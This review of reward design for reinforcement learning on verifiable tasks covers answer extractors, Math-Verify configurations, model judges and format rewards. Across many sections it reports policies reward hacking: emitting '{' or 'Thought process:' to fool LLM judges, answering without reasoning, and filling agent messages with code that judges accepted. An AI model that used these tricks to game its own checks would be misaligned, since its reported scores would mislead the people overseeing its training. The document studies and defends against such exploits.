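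Numeric comparison handles decimals and fractions better, but it needs a tolerance, and a loose one accepts wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on answers that were off by one. Three rejected them all, but the fourth allowed a relative error of 10⁻⁴, so the permitted gap grew with the size of the answer. For answers of 10,000 or more, it accepted every off-by-one answer it could process. *ARS-VLM* allows a relative error of 10⁻³, which would let 2,001 pass for 2,000.

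Xin's audit shows that the error exists, but it does not show that a policy would exploit it, because Xin did not train a model. The closest training evidence comes from arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a far looser tolerance of 10% made the score level off early.

Symbolic comparison uses an algebra program, usually the Python library SymPy, to test whether two expressions are equal. It treats x² − 2x + 1 and (x − 1)² as the same answer. This is usually what the designer wants, but some questions are about the form of the answer. If a question asks the model to expand (x − 1)², the model could copy that expression into the box and earn the reward without expanding it. The same trick could work on many questions that ask it to factor or simplify an expression.

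Some projects use all three methods in turn. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a checker for numerical questions that compares answers as text, then as numbers, then by symbolic algebra, and accepts the answer at the first match. This rejects fewer correct answers than any one method would, but it also accepts any wrong answer that passes one of the three comparisons.

### Math-Verify

Math-Verify is an open library from Hugging Face that extracts answers and compares them symbolically. Its developers wanted to stop a leaderboard from marking correct answers wrong. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that the leaderboard required models to end with a fixed sentence, but many gave the right answer in other words. Math-Verify can find an answer in ordinary prose, such as a fraction in the middle of a sentence. When Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models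 on the leaderboard, the average score rose by 4.66 points.

The library searches for a series of patterns, from the most specific answer formats to looser ones, according to the description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Within each pattern it tries the last match first, and it returns the first candidate it can convert to a SymPy expression. It therefore tends to act like a last-box rule when the output has a readable box, and may fall back on the surrounding text when it doesn't.

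This fallback makes sense for a leaderboard, because the score does not affect the model's weights. During training it does, so a policy could learn to write plausible numbers in its prose if the extractor sometimes accepted one. Verma describes a related failure in an evaluation of a Qwen3 model. The model used up its 512 tokens on reasoning before it reached the boxed answer, and a fallback pattern picked up an intermediate number. This made the model look worse than it was, but during training an intermediate number that matched the reference would earn a reward.

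A project can narrow what Math-Verify accepts. *MC-GRPO* gives boxed answers priority, while NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* turns on both LaTeX and plain-number patterns. Xin found that two configurations of the library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs in which the answer was equivalent to the reference by construction. Naming Math-Verify without its configuration therefore doesn't fully describe a reward.

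Projects also differ in where they use the library. Hu and colleagues use it to evaluate their models but not to train them. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* lists Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, among the evaluation pipelines that rely on the library.

### Fuzzing a checker before training

Developers can look for a verifier's false positives before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does this by fuzzing, which means running a program on many awkward inputs to expose its bugs. For simple arithmetic problems, the study generated outputs with known faults, including contradictory answers, missing markers and values slightly off the right one. In each of ten runs, a deliberately careless checker and a strict one scored 200 outputs, 120 of which were wrong.

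The study then repaired the careless checker one step at a time:

| Version of the checker | Wrong outputs accepted, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Takes the first number anywhere | 100 (83%) |
| Also requires "Final answer:" or a box | 28 (23%) |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 (23%) |
| Also requires a close numeric match | 0 |

The marker made the largest difference, and the contradiction check added nothing. The tighter tolerance removed every remaining error, so the last 28 outputs were presumably near misses, which a contradiction check would not catch. The check might still help against a policy that had learned to hedge.

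In a second test, the study gave 100 outputs, 60 of them wrong, to existing checkers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the wrong outputs, each of which had the reference value in the prose but no marked final answer. The study counts these as wrong because it requires a marked answer, but Hugging Face designed Math-Verify to find answers in prose, so the result partly reflects different definitions of the task. A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted all 40 correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, although it could parse only 76 of the 100, against 90 for Math-Verify. The narrower coverage did no harm on this set, but it might with a real policy, which would write its answers in more varied ways.

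The careless checker's errors were also easy to find by trial and error. A search through a fixed pool of output templates found an error within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all of them. The study also trained a simple learner to choose among the templates. With the careless checker as its reward, the learner reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of its outputs. With the strict checker as its reward, the learner reached an average reward of 0.91, and the strict checker accepted 91% of its outputs.

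The study did not train a language model. The template pool already contained the exploits, so the learner only had to select them, whereas a language model would have to produce them. The zero in the table also covers only the faults that the study generated. Requiring a marker and a tight tolerance clearly fixes known bugs with little downside, but whether it reduces exploits during RLVR is untested.

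### Removing questions that are easy to guess

No extraction rule can stop a policy from guessing on a multiple-choice question, because a lucky guess appears where the rule looks and matches the reference. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If all eight rollouts in a group guess, the chance that at least one earns the reward is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. If the answer is instead an integer from 0 to 999, that chance is 0.8%.

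Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and proofs, which they say their rules have trouble checking. Chen and colleagues also removed true/false questions and questions with several parts. Because their source data contained many wrong questions and answers, they then ran DeepSeek-R1 up to eight times on each question and kept only the questions where the majority answer matched the key, which left about 49,000. Neither group appears to have measured how these removals affected guessing.

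The Big-Math dataset leaves out multiple-choice questions too. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, was more explicit about exploits and also removed questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. DAPO's developers converted the answers in their training data to integers, which are harder to guess than an option from a short list. Integers also suit their checker, which compares text, because an integer can be written in few ways and the checker therefore rejects few correct answers.

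## What strict answer checking costs, and model judges as a remedy

A strict answer checker rewards few wrong answers, but it rejects correct answers written in a form it does not recognise. It can also make a change of format look like a gain in ability. Some projects recover the rejected correct answers by using a language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference. This helps somewhat, but a policy can learn to produce outputs that the language model wrongly accepts.

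### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to questions from four open mathematics datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. However, verl's checker, which mostly compares strings, recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average. The other two checkers can parse LaTeX. Math-Verify recognised 93% on average, and a checker from the developers of Qwen recognised 92%.

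Some of the rejected answers differed from the reference only in form. One question asked for an angle, and the model answered 45° when the reference was π/4. Another had a binomial coefficient as its reference, and the model wrote it out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

Harder and more varied questions made the problem worse. On Skywork-OR1, a difficult mathematics dataset, verl's checker recognised 78% of correct answers. On a dataset that includes physics and finance, the three checkers recognised between 35% and 58%. Math-Verify also missed more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving complex problems that the rules handle badly. A checker that does well on the untrained policy's answers may therefore do worse later in the run.

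These errors affect training even when every rollout is correct. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group reach the right answer, but one writes it in a form the checker rejects. With a perfect checker, the rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect. Instead, the rejected rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the update pushes the policy toward the notation the checker accepts.

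In the controlled arithmetic experiments, false negatives mostly delayed learning rather than limiting how much the model learned. They may do more harm in ordinary training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Repairing such errors during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### Gains that come from formatting

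A checker that reads only boxed answers can also distort comparisons of a model before and after training. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain measured with public extractors was 22.5 points. Lyu found that 82% of this gain came from format, leaving 4.0 points.

One science question from the ARC-Challenge benchmark shows how this happens. The base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gave credit to the trained model alone. This question comes from the set of 500 described in the previous section, on which two more extractors reported even smaller gains:

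| Where the extractor looks | Gain on the same ARC-Challenge outputs |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | +30.6 points |
| In the box or in explicit statements (Lyu's extractor) | +9.8 points |
| In the box, then for letters in the text | +1.0 point |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Lyu's own figure is probably too high. The extractor used for it missed some base-model answers that consisted of a whole option on its own line, while the extractor that gave a gain of 1.0 point found them.

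To check the overall result of 82%, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses without the answer key, and a third settled their disagreements. Based on these readings, formatting accounted for 77% of the reported gain. The sample was too small to show whether the two figures really differ, and no person read the responses. The share also varied with the prompt. It was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 86% when it did not, but a pilot with a different system message gave only 31% for one pair of models on one benchmark.

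The result also has two exceptions. The first is free-form mathematics, where 96% to 97% of readable answers from both the base and trained models were already in boxes, so there was almost no format gain with extractors that read only boxes. The second is the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, for which formatting explained almost none of the gain. Lyu had only one such pair, so the difference could come from the model's size, its training recipe or the base model.

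The mathematics exception depends on the untrained model already using the required marker. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained small models on GSM8K's grade-school problems and scored them with a parser that required the answer after "####". A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's strict score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. When the parser could use the last number in the response if the marker was missing, the gain was only 4.6 points. Rephrasing the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score to 54.4%.

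Rewarding one marker can also make a model worse at using another. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model put an answer after "####" in 95% of its responses when asked to. After training that rewarded boxed answers, this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five seeds and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Almost all the responses that didn't follow the requested format contained a box instead. This would be a loss for a user whose software expects the requested format, even if the model had improved at mathematics.

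Chandak and colleagues found low starting scores in their review of seven papers, and they name answer formats and parsing among the likely causes, along with sampling temperature, output limits and prompts without worked examples. One of the papers reported that random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points from a starting score of about 49%. SimpleRL-Zoo's developers measured the same starting model at about 64%, and from that baseline the gain would be about 7 points. The comparison is rough because Chandak and colleagues used published scores rather than re-running the models, and a better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score too.

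Lyu recommends reporting how often the extractor finds any answer in the base model's outputs. A project can measure this rate before training starts. Lyu also recommends re-scoring saved outputs with a second extractor.

### Rules first, then a judge

A model judge compares the answer with the reference, sometimes with the question as context, to determine whether they match. It can match 45° with π/4 without a rule for converting angles. The most common way to add one is a hybrid verifier, in which rules check each answer first and the judge checks only the answers they do not accept.

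Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model not specially trained as a judge. On answers to the DeepScaleR dataset, Math-Verify alone recognised 93.5% of the correct answers. The judge alone recognised 77.4%, partly because small models can overthink easy cases. The hybrid recognised 96.8%, but the share of accepted answers that were correct fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.6%.

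They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with each verifier. The scores below are from the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training data and evaluation | Rules only | Hybrid without detected hacking | Hybrid with their fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
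| WebInstruct-Verified, graduate-level science questions | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

In the middle column, DeepScaleR uses the untrained judge, and the other two datasets use General-Verifier, another group's answer-checking model. The DeepScaleR hybrid added 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. A gain that small could partly reflect the choice of seed, although hybrids did better than rules on all three datasets. The largest gain was on the science data, where Math-Verify missed more than half of the correct answers.

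Other hybrids have produced similar gains. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that examines only rejected answers, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%. Its false-positive rate is unknown. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. *SearchArt* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, also applies rules first to answers that may be paraphrases, alternative names or translations. If the rules return "inconclusive", a judge assigns a score between 0 and 1.

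Running the rules before the judge saves computation and keeps a weak judge from rejecting correct answers that the rules accept. The policy can still exploit the judge, because a meaningless answer that fails every rule earns the reward if the judge accepts it.

### How policies fooled the judges

Huang and colleagues tried to improve their judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of good judgments. The last column of the table shows the result. The judge improved on ordinary measures. On answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, the share of correct ones it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision also improved.

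To check the reward during training, they sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o as an oracle to score the policy's answers. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward on DeepScaleR rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while the oracle reward fell steeply. Many of the policy's answers had become a single symbol, such as "{", or long strings of meaningless text. The two rewards also diverged on Skywork-OR1 at about step 400 and on the science dataset after about 200 steps. No such gap appeared on DeepScaleR with the rules alone or with the untrained judge.

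The untrained judge could still be fooled. When Huang and colleagues gave it deliberately bad answers, it accepted about 24% of those that consisted of empty symbols. They suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit this.

Using a larger judge does not reliably prevent the problem. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge in which the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write openings such as "Thought process:" and stop. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of its outputs ended up as that phrase.

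The same phrase fooled GPT-4o on 29% of one set of general questions, and a lone colon fooled it on up to 35% of questions in some datasets. This is a problem for anyone using GPT-4o as an oracle. It exposed the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw, but a policy that learned to answer with "Thought process:" might fool both the judge and the oracle.

Huang and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time, while Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a colon 49% of the time on their general questions. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues told general-purpose judges to reject nonsensical answers and did not show them the question. Zhao and colleagues report that removing the question made their judges much harder to fool. Testing a judge is therefore of little use unless the test uses the same prompt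 as the training run.

A judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning may be safer. Huang and colleagues call such judges discriminative verifiers, and argue that they leave the policy no intermediate reasoning to manipulate. In their run with a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, the training and oracle rewards never differed by more than 0.004. The policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint from the run with the untrained judge.

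### Predicting which exploit comes first

A list of answers that fool a judge does not show which of them a policy will learn. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (this is a different Lyu), propose a measure that also accounts for the policy. They call it exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share that use the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy produces 256 responses per step and 2% consist only of "{", which the judge accepts 69% of the time. The judge then rewards about 3.5 of these responses per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.69). If "Thought process:" appears in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 86% of the time, it rewards only about 1.1 such responses per step. The policy should therefore discover the "{" exploit first, even though the judge accepts "Thought process:" at a higher rate.

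Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, seven judges and 14 known patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy matched any of the patterns, too few to study directly. So before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with a small share replaced by each pattern. They varied these shares between seeds so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how well it fooled the judge.

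Exploits became established in 12 of the 36 main runs. Six more runs used only two patterns each, chosen so that exposure and at least one of its parts made different predictions. The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern the policy exploited.

| Measure taken before training | Main runs with an exploit (12) | Two-pattern runs (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 | 2 |
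| How often the policy produces it | 2 | 4 |

This helps explain the difference between the two judges that Huang and colleagues compared. Although the fine-tuned judge was more accurate, the policy exploited it in all three seeds with hard problems. The policy also exploited the untrained judge in one seed, the only one where a pattern's exposure was high enough. The untrained judge may therefore have escaped exploitation in the earlier study because of what that policy happened to write. No policy exploited the half-billion-parameter version of xVerify, which accepted each of the 14 test answers on at most 0.4% of problems.

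The policy learned every exploit on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The judges accepted bad answers about as often on easy problems, but an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage on hard ones because few other rollouts in its group earned a reward.

Blocking one known pattern did not stop the model from exploiting the judge with another. In four repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected a single pattern. When they blocked the pattern that had dominated the original run, the first exploit came only 10 or 20 steps later, using a different pattern. When they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, the one from the original run still dominated.

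Exposure is easy to measure, but it covers only patterns that someone has thought to test. It also predicts only the first exploit, and another pattern that the judge accepts more often can later replace it. The evidence comes from one small policy with exploits deliberately introduced through fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the measure would work for a large model that develops exploits without such fine-tuning.

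### Repairing a judge

Training a judge to reject known tricks protects against more tricks than blocking them individually. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judges rejected nearly all of the test phrases, none of which appeared in the added examples, and still agreed closely with human graders. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the judges only on fixed responses, without a policy that could search for new tricks.

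Gupta and Joshi describe a stronger test of a similar repair. Researchers fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had fooled it, then used it in ten training runs. Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen without it across two datasets. This is good evidence that the repair reduces exploits for one pair of policy and judge. However, a new search still found strings that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

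Judging agents is harder because the judge may have to evaluate whole messages. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone, with a verifier that can also supply training rewards. The verifier compares every action that changes the phone's state with a reference action. Code checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges details that can vary, such as the wording of the reply. Both checks must pass. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging everything alone.

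Verification was weakest on search tasks, where the agent's only checked action is sending the user an answer. The exact checks had little to examine, so the outcome depended mainly on the language model judge. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex code instead of an answer. In one example, the judge accepted a message containing convoluted conditional statements that seemed to count calendar events but gave no result.

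Froger and colleagues added a second judgment of the message's style for every task. They report that this fixed the problem and prevented reward hacking in later experiments, but they do not give counts of exploits with and without the check. The code-filled messages seem to have disappeared, but without those counts it is hard to know whether other false positives replaced them.

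## Keeping or dropping rewards for format

In most recipes with a format reward, a wrong answer can still earn it. Early projects added format rewards so that programs could find the answer and people could read the reasoning. Several later projects removed them, but only some of their reasons concern exploits.

### Why recipes rewarded tags and boxes

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a box around the answer lets a rule check it reliably, and tags around the reasoning make it easier to interpret and analyse. DeepSeek's format reward covered the tags. *LMM-R1* (2025), a recipe for models that handle images as well as text, gives two reasons for its format reward: readability and the need to judge the quality of the reasoning.

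The weight given to format rewards varies widely. DeepSeek gave format and accuracy equal weight, while *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives 0.1 for the format and 1 for a correct answer. Some format checks are very easy to pass. *SATQuest* (2025) includes a function, adapted from Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, that awards 0.25 for each of four tags that appears exactly once, so an output containing only the four tags would earn the full 1.0.

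DeepSeek later added a related reward because its model mixed languages. This reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. It slightly lowered performance in an ablation, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the output more readable.

### Earning the format reward alone

Suppose the right format earns 0.2, a correct answer earns 1, and the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In the other 92% of groups, rewards can differ only because of format.

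If all eight answers in a group are wrong and three of them earn a format reward of 0.2 for using the tags, the mean reward is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.097. GRPO then gives the tagged answers an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. Lowering the format reward to 0.01 would not change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the reward. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be +0.125 and −0.075, and a lower format reward would reduce them.

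This changes if one of the three tagged rollouts is correct. That rollout then gets an advantage of +2.58, the two wrong tagged rollouts get 0, and the untagged ones get −0.52. Once every rollout uses the tags, the format reward stops affecting the advantages, because all rollouts receive the same 0.2.

The main danger is that the policy may learn other behaviors before it fully complies with the format. In the planted-trigger experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the damage depended on how the model behaved when it produced the trigger, and the same should apply to format tags. If the model's tagged outputs tend to contain less reasoning, training will reinforce that too.

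### The shortcuts in Logic-RL

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, kept the format reward and made it stricter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Under their early, looser rules, they saw these behaviors:

- answering directly without a thinking section
- putting the reasoning inside the answer tags
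- guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning
- adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer
- arranging a correct answer in a way that the extractor could not read
- going back to thinking after giving an answer
- repeating the question, or writing a phrase such as "thinking process here", instead of reasoning

Not all of these are exploits. A correct answer loses reward if the extractor can't parse it. The phrase in the last item is close to the placeholder text in the prompt, so the model may have just copied it.

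Xie and colleagues then required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, and the output to contain an extractable conclusion and genuine reasoning. Correct formatting earns +1 and incorrect formatting −1. A correct answer adds 2, a wrong one subtracts 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one subtracts 2. A wrong answer in the right format therefore scores −0.5, higher than an output in the wrong format.

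These rules can stop the model from returning to its thinking section or writing several answer sections, but counting tags can't show whether the text between them is reasoning. Xie and colleagues call their reward system "nearly unhackable", but they give no counts of exploits under the old and new rules, so whether the format reward reduced exploits is untested. It did not prevent learning, since the model's average puzzle accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.89.

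The strict format also limited which starting model Xie and colleagues could use. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write Python code blocks, which often broke the format rules. They tried removing the system prompt and penalizing certain markdown styles, but this did not fully solve the problem, and they chose a different model.

### Four projects that dropped the reward

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the format reward because it could hinder exploration, the model's search through different ways to solve a problem. Many base models can't reliably put an answer in a box at first, so a strict format rule penalizes even correct solutions.

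One experiment compared a reward for correctness alone with one that gave −1 to any output in the wrong format. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and the model collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. The argument that format penalties limit exploration does not fully explain the Qwen result, because that model followed the format from the start.

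This ablation tests a penalty rather than a bonus. Under the penalty, a correct answer outside the box gets −1 and a wrong answer inside it gets 0, so the wrong answer scores higher. With a bonus of 0.2, the correct answer would get 1 and the wrong answer 0.2, if the extractor could find the correct answer outside the box. The result is therefore good evidence against a harsh penalty but weaker evidence against a small bonus.

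Hu and colleagues warn that complicated rewards leave room for hacking and claim that a minimal reward leaves none. That claim goes too far, since a correctness check can accept wrong answers. They also found the format reward unnecessary, because their base models often produced well-formed responses when prompted, and the share that followed the format rose quickly with only a correctness reward.

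*Ring-lite* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model from Inclusion AI, omits a separate format reward because Math-Verify can read many mathematical notations. The prompt still asks for a boxed answer. Chen and colleagues also omit the reward but give no reason. Both projects started from models already fine-tuned on long reasoning examples, so those models had probably learned most of the format.

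| Project | Reward for format | Stated reason | Test of the format term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Added, with equal weight | Readable reasoning that is easy to analyse | None reported |
| Xie and colleagues | +1 or −1 | Shortcuts seen in training | None reported |
| Zeng and colleagues | None | Exploration | Compared with a −1 penalty |
| Hu and colleagues | None | Unnecessary, and room for exploits | Preliminary experiments, no figures |
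| *Ring-lite* | None | Math-Verify parses well enough | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues | None | None given | None reported |

Concern about exploits led Xie and colleagues to tighten the format reward and Hu and colleagues to remove it. Neither group published a comparison that could show which choice works better.

The evidence for a format reward is stronger when agents use tools. *Agent World Model* (2026) compares training with and without a reward for correct formatting at each step. With the reward, format errors quickly became rare and the average rollout took about 27% less time. Without it, the error rate was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. Correct formatting is part of the task in tool use because a malformed tool call is an invalid action, whereas a box around a mathematics answer mainly helps the checker.

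### When format is the only reward

In a small open testbed, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 100 grade-school problems and rewarded only for putting its answer in tags. Over 100 steps, compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, measured by the last number in each output, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. By step 20, compliance had already reached 0.967 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060.

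Another run in the same testbed combined the accuracy and format rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. A run with only the accuracy reward ended at 0.335, so adding the format reward seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. One likely reason is that the model could already solve some of the problems. If all the problems were equally hard, about 91% of groups of eight answers would include at least one correct answer at the starting accuracy of 0.258. Each result comes from one seed and a small test set, so only the collapse in the format-only run is large enough to rely on.

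A format-only reward can also appear to improve a model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any output with a non-empty box. Its MATH-500 score rose 13.8 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on correct answers. The random rewards mentioned earlier added 21.4 points. Rewards unrelated to correctness rarely helped models outside the Qwen family. OLMo's scores stayed roughly flat, and some other models got worse.

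Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out useful habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of outputs with code from 65% to about 90% or more, even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The same model's code blocks conflicted with the format rules in Logic-RL. Those rules may have penalized one of its better ways of solving problems, although logic puzzles could differ from mathematics.

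Part of the gain may also come from the low starting score discussed earlier. The format-trained model reached 63.2%, below the 63.6% that Zeng and colleagues measured for the untrained model in their own evaluation.

### Answering early or outside the tags

A model can also use the tags without doing the reasoning meant to go inside them. Tarek and Beheshti (2025) studied this in medical multiple-choice questions in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*. In one example, the thinking section only stated that the best treatment was ketotifen eye drops, and the answer tags gave the matching letter. In another, the model reasoned step by step, but outside the thinking tags.

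Their proposed reward subtracts a penalty for each behavior:

R = 1.0 × (answer score) − 0.5 × (early-answer penalty) − 0.3 × (structure penalty)

The answer score is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. No score is defined for a correct answer in the wrong format. To find early answers, a small language model measures how similar the thinking section is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity is above a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. The structure penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the thinking section.

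If the model gives a correct answer without reasoning and the similarity is 0.8, it earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This is less than the 1.0 for a correct answer with reasoning, but a lucky guess still earns more than a careful wrong answer, which gets 0.

The table compares models trained with and without the penalties, tested on 200 questions from each of two datasets. One is MedQA, which was also used in training, and the other is a set of health questions from a different benchmark.

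| Model and test | Violation rate, without → with | Accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedQA | 0.23 → 0.05 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, health questions | 0.45 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| Llama3.2-3B, MedQA | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Llama3.2-3B, health questions | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.20 → 0.15 |

The penalties seem to have worked for Qwen, while the results for Llama are mixed. However, Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same detectors that set the penalties, so a model that learned to reveal the answer in different words could avoid both the penalty and the count. Human raters preferred the penalized Llama model's responses to those of the untrained model, but that preference may have come from the rest of the training rather than the penalties.

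### Rewarding format only when the answer is correct

A compromise is to give the format reward only to correct answers. Verma recommends this when the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, and has developed a more elaborate version for a search agent.

The agent's original reward summed five terms. The main one was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matched the reference. Another rewarded answers that the retrieved text supported. The other three penalized using many tool calls, repeating searches and writing malformed calls. The agent could improve its score on the secondary terms even when its answer was wrong.

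By about step 1,000, the training reward had risen to roughly 0.50, but the average share of held-out questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302 as the outputs grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

The replacement reward multiplies the secondary terms by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (secondary terms), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

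The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.311 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.731 when F1 is 1. If the secondary terms add up to 0.4, a completely wrong answer earns 0.4 under the original sum and a correct one earns 1.4. With the gate, they earn 0 and 1.29.

Unlike an all-or-nothing gate, this one still gives partly correct answers some credit for good search behavior. Verma prefers it partly because it is differentiable, but that shouldn't matter much, since GRPO does not differentiate the reward.

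The ablations only partly support Verma's claim that the gate stopped the hacking. A run without the gate had worse results but did not collapse, so the gate is probably not the only thing that prevented a collapse. A run with only F1 as its reward collapsed and made excessive tool calls, which suggests that the secondary reward terms were useful. None of the reported ablations isolates the penalty for malformed calls, the term closest to a format reward.

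A gate can't help much when the model almost never succeeds. In the earlier example, 92% of groups would have no reward, so the model would learn neither the format nor the task from them. Verma suggests fine-tuning the model first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. The gate also removes the penalty for malformed tool calls whenever the answer is completely wrong. The results in *Agent World Model* suggest that a new agent may need that feedback most while it still rarely succeeds.

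On easy problems, a gated reward still creates pressure to follow the format. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and six use the tags, with the same rewards of 1 and 0.2 as before. The tagged rollouts get an advantage of +0.58 and the untagged ones −1.73. The update makes the two untagged solutions less likely because they lack the tags, even though they are correct, but it can't favour a wrong answer over a correct one.

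### The format reward inside the extractor

If the extractor reads only the box, dropping the format reward has much the same effect as a gate. A correct answer earns 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, and a wrong answer earns 0 either way, so the model still gets a reward for using the box, but only when its answer is correct.

Suppose four of eight rollouts reach the right answer, but only two of those four box it. The two boxed answers get an advantage of +1.73, while the two correct but unboxed answers get −0.58, the same as the four wrong ones. This is milder than the −1 penalty that Zeng and colleagues tested, but it still discourages correct solutions from models that have not learned the format.

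The available evidence fits this account. Hu and colleagues read answers only from inside the tags, and their models quickly adopted the format without a separate reward for it. In the small testbed, the accuracy-only run used a lenient extractor that accepted a correct answer anywhere in the output, and compliance with the format fell from 0.390 to 0.062. The two projects used different models and algorithms, so this is not a controlled comparison. Lyu's finding that models box more of their answers after training also fits the account.

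Removing the separate format reward eliminates one exploit, because a wrong answer can no longer earn anything for its tags. The extractor still expects a fixed format, so formatting now causes false negatives, where correct answers are marked wrong, instead of false positives. That is usually better for a model that already follows the format. For a base model that doesn't, brief fine-tuning or a more flexible extractor seems safer than a format penalty. None of the four projects that dropped the reward measured whether other exploits became rarer.

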